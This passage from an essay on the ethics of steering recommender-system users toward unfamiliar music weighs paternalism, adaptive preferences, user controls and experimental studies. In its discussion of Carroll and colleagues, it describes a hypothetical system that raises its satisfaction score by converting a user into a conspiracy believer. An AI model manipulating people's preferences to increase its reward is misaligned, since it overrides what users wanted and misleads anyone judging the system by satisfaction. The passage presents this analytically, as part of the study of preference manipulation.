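The trade-off is easier to see with some invented numbers, which are much simpler than Knight's model. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of a style after k past plays is:

enjoyment = 2k − 0.2k²

Suppose a listener's enjoyment of a style starts at zero, peaks at 5 after five plays and returns to zero after ten. The listener has already played a familiar style six times and has never played an unfamiliar one. One service always plays the style the listener would enjoy more at that moment, and picks the unfamiliar style if there is a tie. Another switches to the unfamiliar style after two more plays of the familiar one.

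| Service | Play 1 | Play 2 | Play 3 | Play 4 | Play 5 | Play 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows current enjoyment | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| Switches after two plays | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 18.2 |

Switching early gives the listener more enjoyment overall, but a short test would not show this. After four plays, the first service is ahead by 14.0 to 10.8. The two are level after five, and the second is ahead only after six.

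Suppose instead that the listener gets half as much from folk at every stage. Following current enjoyment now yields more than switching early (14.9 versus 13.6). The service can't tell the two cases apart from the first hearing, because the listener gets nothing from it in either. So the fact that tastes grow doesn't by itself justify steering anyone towards folk. The service also needs a reason to think this listener would enjoy folk enough to make up for the songs they'd miss, and the most direct way to find out is to play them some folk songs.

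### Wanting only what is on offer

An adaptive preference is one formed or changed by the options and experiences a person has had. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), focuses on a narrower kind. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster argues that people can similarly stop wanting what they can't have, through a process they neither choose nor notice. If an arrangement has caused people to give up on something in this way, their contentment is poor evidence that the arrangement is good for them.

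Elster didn't think every change of taste was suspect, since people can deliberately train themselves to want what is within reach, and they can learn from experience. One way to recognise learning is to see whether the new preference lasts when circumstances change again. Suppose someone moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If they return to the country and prefer that again, their preference has simply followed their surroundings, but if they still prefer the city after living in both places, they may well have learned something.

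In *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) apply a similar idea to music. They model taste as something that changes with each encounter, and compare their model with the music markets of Italy, Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They argue that listeners' choices can't reliably show whether a market serves them well, because their tastes adapt to impoverished surroundings.

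If that is right, it further weakens the critic's first premise, because a listener's plays may reflect a narrow supply. But the fox wanted the grapes before it gave up on them, whereas most people who listen only to pop have never wanted folk and could find some in seconds by searching. They are better described as not knowing what they might like. A person whom a service has turned into a folk fan has also adapted to their surroundings, and calling any listener's surroundings impoverished requires a standard for a rich musical life that doesn't come from that listener's present taste.

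### A right to be an exception

The philosopher Eleonora Viganò argues that a recommender without diversity wrongs its users even if they are happy with it. What people do now affects who they will be in ten years, but their future selves have no say in what they do now. Viganò holds that a person's future self matters as much as their present self, and so has a claim to the conditions anyone needs to pursue their values, whatever those turn out to be. Viganò developed this right to an open present from Joel Feinberg's argument that parents shouldn't close off options their children will want as adults.

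In Viganò's view, a service that recommends only what resembles a user's past choices violates this right, because it tends to keep the user's future tastes and plans the same as their present ones. Collaborative filtering without diversity violates another right, to be treated as an individual, because it predicts that a person will like whatever similar people liked. Viganò combines the two into a right to be an exception to predictions, under which a service may not base recommendations only on a user's past choices or a group's. The right isn't absolute. For example, a service may have little except group data to use for a new user.

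Viganò answers the charge of stealthy paternalism with the cafeteria argument that some arrangement of options is unavoidable, and adds that services should pick one that protects users' capacity to choose. Some people argue that a service owes its users novelty only if they value it. Viganò thinks this makes respect for people depend on whether they enjoy variety. Others doubt that a future self can have rights before it exists. Viganò replies that injecting someone with a virus that will kill them in ten years violates their right to life just as a faster virus would.

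The virus is a much clearer case than a narrow playlist. Viganò's examples of what a future self needs are health, an adequate education, an income and basic rights, and ten years of similar pop songs threaten none of them. Viganò replies elsewhere that a lack of variety gradually limits experience and self-knowledge, which any good life needs. That might be true of someone who got all their culture through one narrow recommender, but the studies in the previous section give little reason to think many people are in this position.

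At most, the right requires a service to offer some unfamiliar music. A separate row would do that, so the argument doesn't determine how high λ, the weight on diversity, should be. A fixed diversity term is also an odd way to treat people as individuals, since it gives folk music the same bonus for every pop fan. And if the right belongs to the listener's future self, it's unclear whether someone who asks for nothing but pop can give it up on that self's behalf. If they can't, the service would have to overrule them, which is what the critic objected to.

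### Earlier, present and later taste

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare several ways of judging a system that can change what its users want. They write about AI systems in general and treat recommenders as one example. Three of their measures are:

earlier taste: total value of all plays, judged by the user's taste at the start

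present taste: total value of all plays, each judged by the user's taste at that moment

later taste: total value of all plays, judged by the user's taste at the end

People often have conflicting wants at a single moment, as the two-selves model showed, but these measures disagree even when they don't. Applied to the invented example, they give:

| Taste used | Good new style: follows current enjoyment | Good new style: switches early | Half-as-good style: follows current enjoyment | Half-as-good style: switches early |
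|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 19.2 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| Present | 15.8 | 18.2 | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| Later | 6.4 | 25.6 | 3.2 | 16.0 |

Steering always looks bad when judged by the listener's earlier taste, because the listener starts out getting nothing from the new style. Carroll and colleagues warn that using this measure can cause "reward lock-in", in which the system keeps serving tastes the person may have outgrown or would have been glad to outgrow. For example, a service that kept everyone to the preferences they had at fifteen would score well on this measure.

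Present taste seems fairer, since it counts what people get out of each song as they hear it. It's also the closest of the three to what many engagement-maximising recommenders optimise, if they plan several steps ahead. But it can reward a system for making people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one scores minus 100 points but turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores plus 100. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction over more than two steps will convert him, although he would have hated the idea beforehand.

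Judging by later taste is worse still in this respect, because it ignores the views Bob held at the start. The invented example shows how misleading this can be. With the half-as-good style, switching early gives the listener less enjoyment over the six plays but scores 16.0 against 3.2 on later taste. The main reason is that the other listener ends up sick of the familiar style, which lowers the score for everything they played. If the steered listener compared both sequences using the taste they ended up with, they would prefer the one they didn't get, by 17.6 to 16.0. A satisfaction survey comparing the two groups of listeners would therefore favour steering, even though the steered listeners would rather not have been steered.

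Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter standard. A system is unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as inaction when judged by every taste the person might come to have. In the invented example, if leaving the listener alone means following current enjoyment, the early switch fails because it does worse by the listener's earlier taste. Most attempts to introduce people to something they don't yet like would fail too. The standard also assumes that the system could do nothing, which is not obviously possible for a service that has to put some song first. Carroll and colleagues compare eight measures in all and conclude that each either allows objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

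Their next observation matters even more for music. The same numbers in Bob's case could fit a story in which the influence would seem desirable. Suppose Bob dislikes opera, sits through one, and loves every opera he hears afterwards. His scores could exactly match those in the conspiracy case. So a service can't tell whether it has educated or manipulated someone just by measuring how much their satisfaction changed.

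### When the steering produces the approval

Defenders of steering often say that people will thank the service later. Thaler and Sunstein use a version of this to test whether a nudge is acceptable, asking whether it makes people better off as judged by themselves. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains that this means the judgement people would make after the nudge, with full information, time to reflect and no irrational biases. These conditions remove mistakes but leave in place any preference the nudge created.

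Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges the problem that people would sometimes be content with the results of two or more different nudges, or would acquire their later preferences from the nudge itself. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, concede that the test gives no single answer for life-changing decisions, since people might be happy either way. Discovering folk music seldom changes a person's life, but the same problem could arise on a small scale. If a service could have made a listener a fan of either folk or jazz, and the listener would have been grateful in both cases, that gratitude is no reason to choose folk over jazz.

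Pettigrew's main example is someone who prefers to stay childless but would love being a parent. If the government nudges this person into adopting a child, they will be glad afterwards, because parenthood will have changed their values. Pettigrew thinks it is wrong to count this as a success. Requiring people's approval both before and after the change can fail too. Pettigrew imagines another person who values a childless life at 120 and parenthood at 128. If they adopt, they will come to value parenthood at 12 and a childless life at 8. They would approve of adopting at both times, yet they would value their life as a parent far less than they value their childless life now.

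Something like this can happen with taste. Nguyen's lost appetite for fast-food burgers was probably an improvement, if better food gave Nguyen more pleasure than the burgers had. But a person could also learn to look down on everything they used to enjoy and find little to replace it. They might still be proud of their new standards and never want the old ones back.

Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's different selves, giving each a weight. In the first case, the would-be parent values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8 beforehand, and would value parenthood at 128 afterwards. If the present self counts for three quarters and the future self for one quarter, parenthood scores 38 and childlessness 12, so the nudge becomes legitimate. With these numbers, any weight above one thirtieth on the future self would be enough. This suggests a weakness in the method, because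 a service that can make people enthusiastic enough can make its nudges legitimate almost regardless of what they wanted before. Pettigrew allows people to give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them, but acknowledges that many people have never settled on any weights.

### Growth or conditioning?

Ignoring all approval that depends on exposure would be too strict. People get much of their taste from their parents' records, their friends and the radio they heard as teenagers, and hardly anyone thinks this makes their love of a song worthless. If outside influence discredited later approval, it would also discredit the critic's appeal to present taste. The test should be whether the listener has come to appreciate something in the music or has only got used to it.

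A service could test this by giving each group of listeners a different unfamiliar style for several months, choosing some styles because experts or similar listeners admire them and others at random. If every group became equally fond of what it heard, that would suggest that exposure was the main cause. If listeners warmed to some styles and tired of others, as viewers did with Millais and Kinkade, their approval would be some evidence about the music itself. The service should include people who dropped out or stopped playing the new style, because a survey of those who stayed would mostly reach people who had come to like it.

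Elster's point about reversibility suggests another check: stop the recommendations and see what people play on their own. The effect of four weeks of electronic music on openness had largely disappeared a month later, and the changes in podcast listening on Spotify also faded quickly. Both therefore look more like responses to current exposure than lasting changes of taste. But a lasting taste isn't necessarily growth, since an advertising jingle can also stay with someone for forty years.

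What exposure has taught people also matters. The listeners who learned that electronic music can include acoustic instruments learned something true, whether or not they liked the music. Someone who can now follow a fugue, or tell two folk singers apart, has gained an ability that repetition alone wouldn't explain. A listener who still enjoys pop as well as folk is also better placed to compare them than one who can no longer stand pop.

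The service could tell people what it did. Suppose a listener learns that the service pushed folk on their home page for a year because someone at the company thought their taste was narrow. If they keep playing folk because of what they hear in it, the taste now seems to be their own, even if they resent the company for not asking.

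## Is steering acceptable if the user can turn it off?

A service that tells listeners it has been promoting folk can also let them turn the promotion off. Supporters of libertarian paternalism think whether the steering is acceptable depends mostly on this option, even if the service never asked permission.

### Thaler and Sunstein's two conditions

The fullest early statement of the view is Sunstein and Thaler's *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003). They want companies as well as governments to steer people in directions that will improve their welfare, but insist that people should generally be free to opt out. In the most cautious versions, opting out takes almost no effort. Thaler and Sunstein build this into their definition in their 2008 book *Nudge*, where an intervention counts as a mere nudge only if it is "easy and cheap to avoid". In a blog post, *Libertarian Paternalism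 and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*, Sunstein calls many of their proposals a kind of "one-click paternalism". An easy exit respects people who disagree, and it limits the damage when whoever does the steering is confused or has bad motives.

The other condition is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", rather than by its designer.

Sunstein and Thaler explain that libertarian paternalists deliberately move people toward something better rather than trying to track what they would choose anyway. A diversity term resembles libertarian paternalism in this respect, whereas a relevance score tracks what users would choose.

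Thaler and Sunstein's case for nudging is weaker for songs than for pensions. They think people choose well when they have experience and good information, as with ice-cream flavours, and badly when they have neither, as with medical treatments. *Nudge* adds that nudges are well suited to choices that are rare and difficult, or whose bad effects take years to show. Choosing music is more like choosing ice cream, since someone may pick dozens of songs a day and know within a minute whether they like one. But they lack that experience with a style they have never tried. The argument therefore gives more support to occasionally introducing listeners to an unfamiliar style, such as folk, than to giving that style a permanent ranking bonus.

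### What counts as getting out?

In the five-song example, the diversity term put D, a folk track, in second place and pushed C, a pop track, off a list of three. A listener who would rather not have this has several ways to respond:

| What the listener does | What it costs | What it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Skips D | A second | This play of D |
| Scrolls past the whole row | A second or two | Tonight's contact with the row |
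| Searches for C | Typing a title they must already know | The loss of C tonight |
| Moves to another service | Playlists, listening history and some trouble | All of this service's steering |
| Turns off the diversity term | One click, if there is a switch | The steering, and nothing else |

Only the last of these is the kind of exit Thaler and Sunstein have in mind, because it is easy and it ends the policy. Skipping is also easy, but a listener who skips D refuses only that song. Even if enough skips push D off the list, the recommender can replace it with one of many other songs from outside pop, chosen for the same reason. Someone who skips every folk track may find a bossa nova track there next week.

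Scrolling past unfamiliar music is enough of an opt-out only when that music has its own row and hasn't taken another song's place. Cafeteria customers who walk past the salad can still see the cake further along, but on a phone showing three songs, skipping the unfamiliar one doesn't reveal the song it replaced.

The problem gets worse if the service hides the steering. Listeners then misread D's high place as a prediction that they will like it, and they also have no reason to look for a switch because they don't know there is anything to switch off.

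### Whose judgement, and when?

The economist Robert Sugden (2016) argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that Thaler and Sunstein's phrase "as judged by themselves" can refer to two different tests. He argues that they switch between the two, and that much of the persuasive success of their book *Nudge* depends on this.

On one reading, nudges should follow the judgement people would make if they were fully informed and free of error. This covers a great many nudges, but Sugden thinks it lets designers rely on their own opinion of what is good for people. Thaler and Sunstein don't identify any particular error in how overweight Americans reason about food. They take it as obvious that obesity is bad for people, and infer that some error must be responsible. Sugden imagines Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and sincerely thinks it is sensible. An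 expert may have good grounds for thinking that Bill is wrong, but not for saying that he wanted someone to nudge him.

On the other reading, the test relies on a judgement people already hold, even while they act against it. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts that dinner guests were filling up on, and they immediately thanked him. They wanted to stop eating but were finding it hard. Sugden agrees that the test makes sense here, but doubts that such cases are common enough to justify everything Thaler and Sunstein propose.

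Both readings can apply to music. A service that decides a listener is in a rut because they have played pop for ten years treats the result as evidence of a mistake, as the obesity argument does. A listener who saves folk albums but never gets around to playing them is more like the dinner guests.

Sunstein replies that the test was always meant to restrict what paternalists may do, not to rebut the charge of paternalism, which he and Thaler accept. He compares a good nudge to a satnav, which is paternalistic about means because it is designed to find a better route than the driver would, but leaves the destination to the driver. Many cases are this simple because the person had the goal before anyone nudged them. Luke has heart disease, sometimes forgets his pills and is glad of his doctor's text messages. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and gives up after the government puts graphic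 pictures on cigarette packets.

Mary's case is harder because she prefers whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, cheap or expensive. Sunstein thinks the designer then has to find out which plan would be better for her, or look at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. The test still excludes some outcomes. Gretchen eats more salad after her employer rearranges the cafeteria, and she enjoys it. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the test.

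In a reply to Sunstein, Sugden argues that what people judge best can depend on the setting in which they consider the question, as well as on whether they are asked before or after. Another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, agrees to an operation because his doctor has stressed how much he stands to lose without it. Sugden adds that, just before surgery, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Asking Thomas can't settle which view is really his, because his answer depends on what he has just read.

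Listeners' opinions of unfamiliar music can vary in the same way. They may be glad of it on a free Sunday afternoon but find it irritating while cooking on a Tuesday, and neither opinion has to be mistaken. A service could respect both by letting people have different settings for different occasions.

Sugden also objects to the satnav comparison. He argues that if a satnav is paternalistic, then so is every car mechanic and gardener, and the word stops being useful. The comparison is also weak when applied to recommenders, because a driver types in a destination, while most people open a music app without stating a goal. A service that broadens their listening unasked is like a satnav that takes someone to the mountains because they always drive to the same beach.

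Scoccia (2018), in *Paternalisms and Nudges*, similarly concludes that defending Thaler and Sunstein's nudges will often mean overriding people's ends. Libertarian critics say that smoking and overeating are often perfectly rational. Scoccia thinks this is difficult to establish either way, but agrees with the critics that Thaler and Sunstein don't take people's true preferences seriously. In Scoccia's view, the nudges can only be defended as prudent for the people affected, and many of those people prefer what is imprudent.

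That fallback is much less help to a music service. A health campaigner can point out that smoking shortens lives, and even smokers who value the pleasure more will usually agree that this is a real loss. Listening only to pop doesn't shorten anyone's life. Because listeners have so little prudential interest in hearing folk, a service that promotes it for their sake has to rely on what they already care about or on the claim that folk is worth more than they think.

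### Nudges people can see, and nudges they can't

Some critics object to nudges less for their aims than for often bypassing people's reasoning. Sunstein and Thaler grant that autonomy matters in its own right, but they think it would be "fanatical" to let it override all other considerations in the kinds of cases they discuss, and they say that freedom to opt out accommodates it. Sunstein adds that many nudges give people something to reason with, such as a reminder or a calorie label. A recommender does the same when it labels a song "Folk, by a singer you haven't heard", but not when it raises the song's ranking without telling the user.

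Enoch argues in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* that even an open nudge may reduce people's autonomy. He distinguishes having the final say over what one does from living by one's deep commitments. Suppose someone who keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon eats every day in a cafeteria whose owner has deliberately put the bacon below eye level. The customer can still take the bacon, and does in fact keep kosher, so both values seem intact, but the link between them is missing. Similarly, a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by luck hasn't achieved what an archer who hits it through skill has. "They keep kosher, and it was their choice" doesn't fully explain why the customer didn't take the bacon, because it omits the owner's decision about where to put it.

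Enoch thinks every effective nudge has this drawback, including one meant to counteract other influences. This bears on the defence that a diversity term merely offsets the effect of an engagement ranking. Enoch says a government that nudges people to offset manipulative advertising respects their autonomy less than if it exposed the advertisers' methods and explained how to resist them. A service could likewise show listeners how it ranks songs for engagement before adding a second influence.

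The harm comes in degrees, however, and Enoch accepts that it is trivial in trivial matters. Many open nudges that people have agreed to aren't wrong at all. Whether someone hears D or C tonight is about as trivial as choices get. But Enoch also describes a person who raises holiday plans with a partner only after a good dinner, when the partner is more likely to give way. He then asks us to imagine a relationship in which almost everything happened that way. A recommender that picks most of what someone hears for ten years is more like that relationship than like the single dinner.

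Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that people can reason well even when nudged. This leaves a different worry, that designers can rely on people to guide themselves toward the designers' own ends. A listener might carefully compare A, D and B and pick D for good reasons, without having had any say in why the recommender offered those three.

The most direct treatment of diversity nudges comes from research on news. *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2018) weighs them against two ideas of liberty. If liberty means freedom from interference, a recommender shouldn't insert varied items against a user's wishes, even if that user is generally open to variety. If it means being able to direct one's own life, people also need good options to choose from, and a recommender can increase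 their autonomy by finding varied items they want but would otherwise miss.

To decide when a nudge becomes manipulation, Helberger and colleagues use a scheme by Pelle Hansen and Andreas Jespersen. It asks whether people can see the influence, and whether it works on their deliberate thinking or on habit. Music services could supply an example of each combination:

| | Listeners can see the influence | Listeners can't see it |
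|---|---|---|
| Works on deliberate thinking | A note that nearly everything they played this month was pop | "Because you like pop" on a song picked for another reason |
| Works on habit | A labelled row of unfamiliar music at the top of the page | A secret bonus for unfamiliar music |

Helberger and colleagues object least to open prompts that encourage users to think. They call hidden manipulation of choices a "no-go area", even for a noble aim, partly because it makes people responsible for decisions they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Open influences on habit fall in between, because people have little conscious control over an automatic response even when they can see what is influencing it. If a service visibly changes a user's default to include more categories than the user chose, they think it may also need to let the user reset the default, pick a different ranking method or complain.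 They suggest it could ask people to review their settings from time to time, though not too often.

Their reasons for wanting varied news, such as better-informed citizens and a hearing for minority views, carry less weight when someone is choosing what to play while cooking. Even with news, politicians have been uneasy about shaping what people consume. In 2013, a UK House of Lords committee concluded that measures to encourage diversity should be limited to what is on offer.

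### Offering tools instead

A milder alternative to nudging people to read or listen diversely is to give them tools for doing so and let them decide whether to use them. In legal debate about recommenders in Europe, nudging is described as libertarian paternalism and providing tools as plain libertarianism. Nudging presumably does more to stop people sticking to what they already agree with, because it reaches those who would never use the tools, but the tools leave people freer. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and receive information. It arguably requires states to secure access to a range of views online while leaving people free to ignore them, and either approach could satisfy both requirements.

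*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) surveys the many tools that large platforms offered by late 2026. On 13 October, Meta announced controls for Facebook that let users describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. A language model interprets what they write, and the recommendations can change within the same session. Meta combines these instructions with the signals it already uses. Instagram has topic controls that apply across its main sections, and a reset, after which it learns again from what the user does. TikTok offers topic controls and keyword filters, but warns that the topic controls won't remove a subject completely. On Threads, users can address the algorithm in a public post.

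Most of these controls let a person ask for more gardening or less football, but not decide how far the service should stray from its own predictions. Wu and colleagues find that many existing controls are simple on/off switches, and that designers usually adjust diversity where users can't control it. Controls that accept ordinary language may help, since anyone can type "stop playing me things I don't know". But they can't easily tell whether the system has lowered the diversity weight or only recorded a dislike of the last few songs.

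Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the platforms it covers to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any ways users can influence them, so a diversity bonus large enough to be a main parameter should appear in that explanation. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

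This second rule gives users a real way to opt out, but the opt-out is too broad to address the paternalism objection well. A feed without profiling might list the newest items first or show everyone the chart. Someone who likes personal recommendations and dislikes only the diversity term would have to give up both. They might also find the unprofiled feed full of music they don't know.

### How many people use the controls?

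Good figures on the use of recommender controls are hard to find. Helberger and colleagues cite studies in which people generally liked being able to tune their recommendations, but people who like a slider in a study may not make the effort to find one in a menu at home.

The closest figure comes from gambling. Sugden cites news coverage of a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, which offered a "panic button" that let people lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. About 3,000 users a week, or roughly 0.1 per cent, did so. Even if nobody used the button twice, only about 6 per cent would use it in a year. Locking an account is a drastic step that many gamblers have no reason to take, so a diversity slider might well be more popular.

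Sugden offers this as a better kind of evidence than a survey by Sunstein, in which 70 per cent of about 200 people agreed that they had some self-control issue. The question covered any issue, "large or small", and began by telling respondents that many people believe they have one, which Sugden points out is a classic nudge.

If few people change the settings, the default decides what almost everyone gets. In the study of retirement savings mentioned earlier, more than a third of the staff seem to have ended up with whatever the default was. Listeners who leave a diversity setting on may like it, or may never have noticed it. The same is true of listeners who leave an engagement ranking unchanged, so neither kind of service can claim that users consent to a setting just because they haven't changed it.

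### When people ignore their own instructions

Trattner asks what should happen when someone gives an instruction and then acts against it. In one example, a friend is being tested for a serious illness, and you spend two weeks reading all you can about it. The results are reassuring and you move on, but your feed may keep showing you articles about the illness. You might tell it to stop, and then read one related article a month later. If that is enough to bring the subject back, your instruction had little effect.

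A service that treats an instruction as one signal among many will gradually forget it. Suppose that a listener asks for half their music to be folk, and that the service counts this request as equal to 20 plays, ten of them folk. Over the next month the listener plays 80 songs, and only five are folk. The service now estimates the share of folk they want as:

(10 + 5) ÷ (20 + 80) = 15 per cent

The listener never withdrew the request for half, yet the service is now acting on less than a third of it.

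Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it. Users should also be able to suspend one interest that the system has inferred without losing the rest, and the platform should explain what it will show instead. The system can keep adapting how it responds to a softer request to "show less". Trattner would check these controls by testing whether an excluded topic comes back early.

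Turning up a diversity setting also resembles binding oneself in advance, which people do with varying strictness. Sunstein and Thaler describe employers who invited staff to commit part of their future pay rises to savings. Many agreed to try it, and few left, although they could at any time. The gambling lock is stricter because it holds for a fixed period even if the person changes their mind. Enoch suggests a lighter method, keeping chocolate in the department office rather than one's own.

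The savings plan is the better model for music. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein treats libertarian paternalism as a presumption that allows for some mandates, such as compulsory seatbelts, but going back to pop music isn't dangerous in the way that driving without a seatbelt is. A service also shouldn't assume that people who ask for variety want to be held to it. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden argues that people want to constrain their own future choices less often than some critics suppose.

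Users should also be able to turn steering off because people tend to ask for more variety than they turn out to enjoy, as the studies of snacks and songs found. When a listener asks for unfamiliar music and then skips it, the reason may be weak will or a bad forecast of what they would like. If the service follows the skips, it overrules the request without telling them. If it follows Trattner's rule strictly, it may keep recommending folk music to someone who now knows that they dislike it. The service could instead ask, after about twenty skipped songs, whether the listener wants to keep the setting. If Sugden is right about context, the timing will affect the answer, so the question shouldn't always come straight after a skip.

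### When a diversity nudge meets the objection

Unlike a diversity setting that listeners knowingly turn on, a nudge that is on by default has no consent behind it. It can still answer most of the objection if it serves an aim the listener already has and is easy to notice and to stop. In practice, this requires five things:

- The listener can tell that the service is promoting unfamiliar music, and roughly which songs this affects. A label on the row is enough, but a sentence in the terms of service isn't.
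- One action turns off the promotion, leaves the other recommendations personalised, and stays in force until the listener changes it.
- The listener has given some sign of wanting this music, for example by asking for it, saving it or enjoying it when it came up before. Being grateful afterwards isn't enough, because the steering may have produced the gratitude.
- Repeated skips lead the service to reduce the promotion or, if the listener had asked for it, to check whether they still want it.
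- The service doesn't count an untouched default as agreement.

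## Are users better off, by their own account, when they are steered?

Defenders of nudging usually claim that it makes people better off by their own judgment. Researchers can test this by steering some people and asking what they think. So far, people choose more unfamiliar books and songs when a service promotes them, but they don't say they are much happier. In the best experiment, they were slightly less happy.

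### Labels on unfamiliar books

Alves and colleagues ran that experiment in February and March 2022 with 1,064 users of Livros & Citações, a Brazilian social site for book recommendations. More than 90 per cent were women, over half were aged 18 to 25, and most were keen readers. They installed an app the researchers had built for the study and picked their favourite genres from a list of six: fantasy, horror, non-fiction, romance, suspense and young adult. The app then recommended 24 books, half from those favourites and half from the other genres, in alternating order. The researchers chose the books by hand, mixing well-rated titles with new releases from independent publishers and first-time authors.

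The researchers randomly assigned 544 people to see the list unchanged and 520 to see the same kind of list with a short label on every off-profile book. Some labels gave the number of people who had added the book that day ("Favorited 36 times today") or the percentage of readers who liked it. Others marked the book as a bestseller, mentioned a planned Netflix adaptation, or named a celebrity who recommended it, such as Stephen King. The researchers made up the daily counts but say that the ratings and endorsements were real.

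Participants added as many books as they liked to a reading list. Afterwards, 762 of them answered twelve questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column of the table shows each difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers varied.

| | Without labels | With labels | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-profile books added per person | 1.38 | 1.68 | +0.27 |
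| Satisfied with the books they chose | 4.19 | 4.05 | −0.13 |
| Satisfied with the app | 4.25 | 4.10 | −0.16 |
| Would use the app again | 4.48 | 4.31 | −0.19 |
| Eager to read the books they chose | 4.37 | 4.32 | −0.05 |
| Understood why the app recommended the books | 4.18 | 4.03 | −0.14 |
| Discovered new books that interested them | 3.97 | 4.05 | +0.07 |

The labels raised the share of people who added at least one off-profile book from 75 to 85 per cent. Reading lists stayed about the same length, so the extra off-profile books mostly replaced books from readers' favourite genres. People chose more non-fiction and less romance.

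People who saw the labels were less satisfied, even though both groups had the same options. Alves and colleagues suggest that the labels drew attention to books that didn't match the tastes readers had just declared, which would also explain why people who saw the labels found the recommendations harder to understand. The labels may also have made choosing more tiring, since people who saw them took five and a half minutes instead of just over four. Or some readers may have added a book because Stephen King liked it and then felt less sure that they wanted it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

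The drop in satisfaction is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the labels changed people's choices. Every difference in the table except the last is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But when researchers ask twelve questions, some differences can look significant by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by twelve, and only the difference in eagerness to read, the smallest in the table, would then barely pass. Still, people who saw labels gave lower average answers to ten of the twelve questions, so the drop is probably real.

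Every list in the experiment included some books from outside the reader's favourite genres, so the experiment tested the effect of pushing these off-profile books, not of including them. It doesn't show that unfamiliar books make people unhappy. Without any labels, people filled 30 per cent of their reading lists with off-profile books and gave the app 4.25 out of 5 for satisfaction. This favours letting people come across unfamiliar books over persuading people to choose them. But persuasion doesn't always lower satisfaction. Alves and colleagues cite a study of food choices in which combining a default with a social cue changed what people picked without making them less satisfied.

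The researchers defend their nudges as transparent, but an invented count of other readers is a small lie. They also suggest that people took longer because they were reflecting more, though they acknowledge elsewhere that the labels may only have distracted people. About 100 people in each group left comments, and none of those who saw the labels mentioned them.

People also answered the questions before they could have read the books, so the study measures how they felt about choosing, which is only part of what "better off" means. Someone might be annoyed at choosing a horror novel on a celebrity's advice and then love it, or be pleased with the choice and give up on the book after ten pages.

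### Six weeks in an unfamiliar genre

People may accept steering more readily when they have agreed to explore. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) paid Spotify users to explore a new genre over six weeks. Each person chose from a list of 13 genres that put those furthest from their own listening at the top. The researchers had used this order in the exploratory music study mentioned at the start, where it had less effect on people who were more engaged with music. In the 2022 study, people mostly chose genres near the top.

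The researchers then made each person a playlist from the chosen genre, using this formula:

score = w × match with the listener's taste + (1 − w) × how typical the song is of the genre

Some people started with w at 0.2, which gave them mostly typical songs, and others at 0.8, which gave them the songs closest to their own taste. From the second session, they could change w with a slider. The analysis covers 338 people who completed at least two sessions, of whom 251 completed all four.

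The starting value affected where people first set the slider, but the effect soon faded. On average, they settled at about 0.6, a fairly even mix. They came to find the playlists more personal and more helpful for exploring the genre, but no more satisfying. The share who said they had listened to the playlist more than once fell from 86 per cent after the first session to 55 per cent after the third.

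People who chose a genre far from their usual taste were more satisfied with songs typical of that genre than with the songs in it closest to what they already liked. For people who chose a nearby genre, the type of song made little difference. Perhaps someone who has decided to try classical music wants to hear what classical fans hear, and is disappointed by a selection that sounds as much like pop as possible. If so, some services may be too cautious in introducing unfamiliar music to listeners who asked for it.

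After six weeks, the songs people played most on Spotify had moved slightly closer to the genre they were exploring. Everyone used the tool, so there was no comparison group, and Liang and Willemsen accept that something else may have caused the change. The study's own playlists could explain part of it, since people had agreed to play them. Daily Spotify users changed less, and those playlists would have been a smaller share of their listening.

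These listeners picked the genre themselves, knew what the playlists were for and could adjust them. The study therefore supports diversity settings that people choose to turn on, but provides little evidence about a service that adds folk to their home page without asking.

### Diversity that nobody notices

In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues had people use a Swiss news app for five weeks without telling them whether their articles were chosen for variety. One group received articles that matched their own political position, another received articles from across the political spectrum, and a third received the newest articles first. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how much they used the app, how easy they found it or how useful they found the news.

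This is only mildly reassuring for diversity, because the group with varied news had 28 people and the group with matching news had 35. By the usual standards, a comparison that small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The largest drop in the table of Brazilian results is 0.19, and the Swiss study could easily have missed a loss of satisfaction three times as large.

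The readers of varied news also didn't rate it as more varied than the other groups rated theirs. One reason may be that, on average, their articles were only a little further from their own politics than the articles of people who got the newest first (0.43 against 0.35, where positions on each political dimension run from −1 to 1). Film viewers can overlook variety too. In experiments that Alves and colleagues describe, researchers put comedies into lists of recommended action films, and whether people noticed depended on where the comedies appeared.

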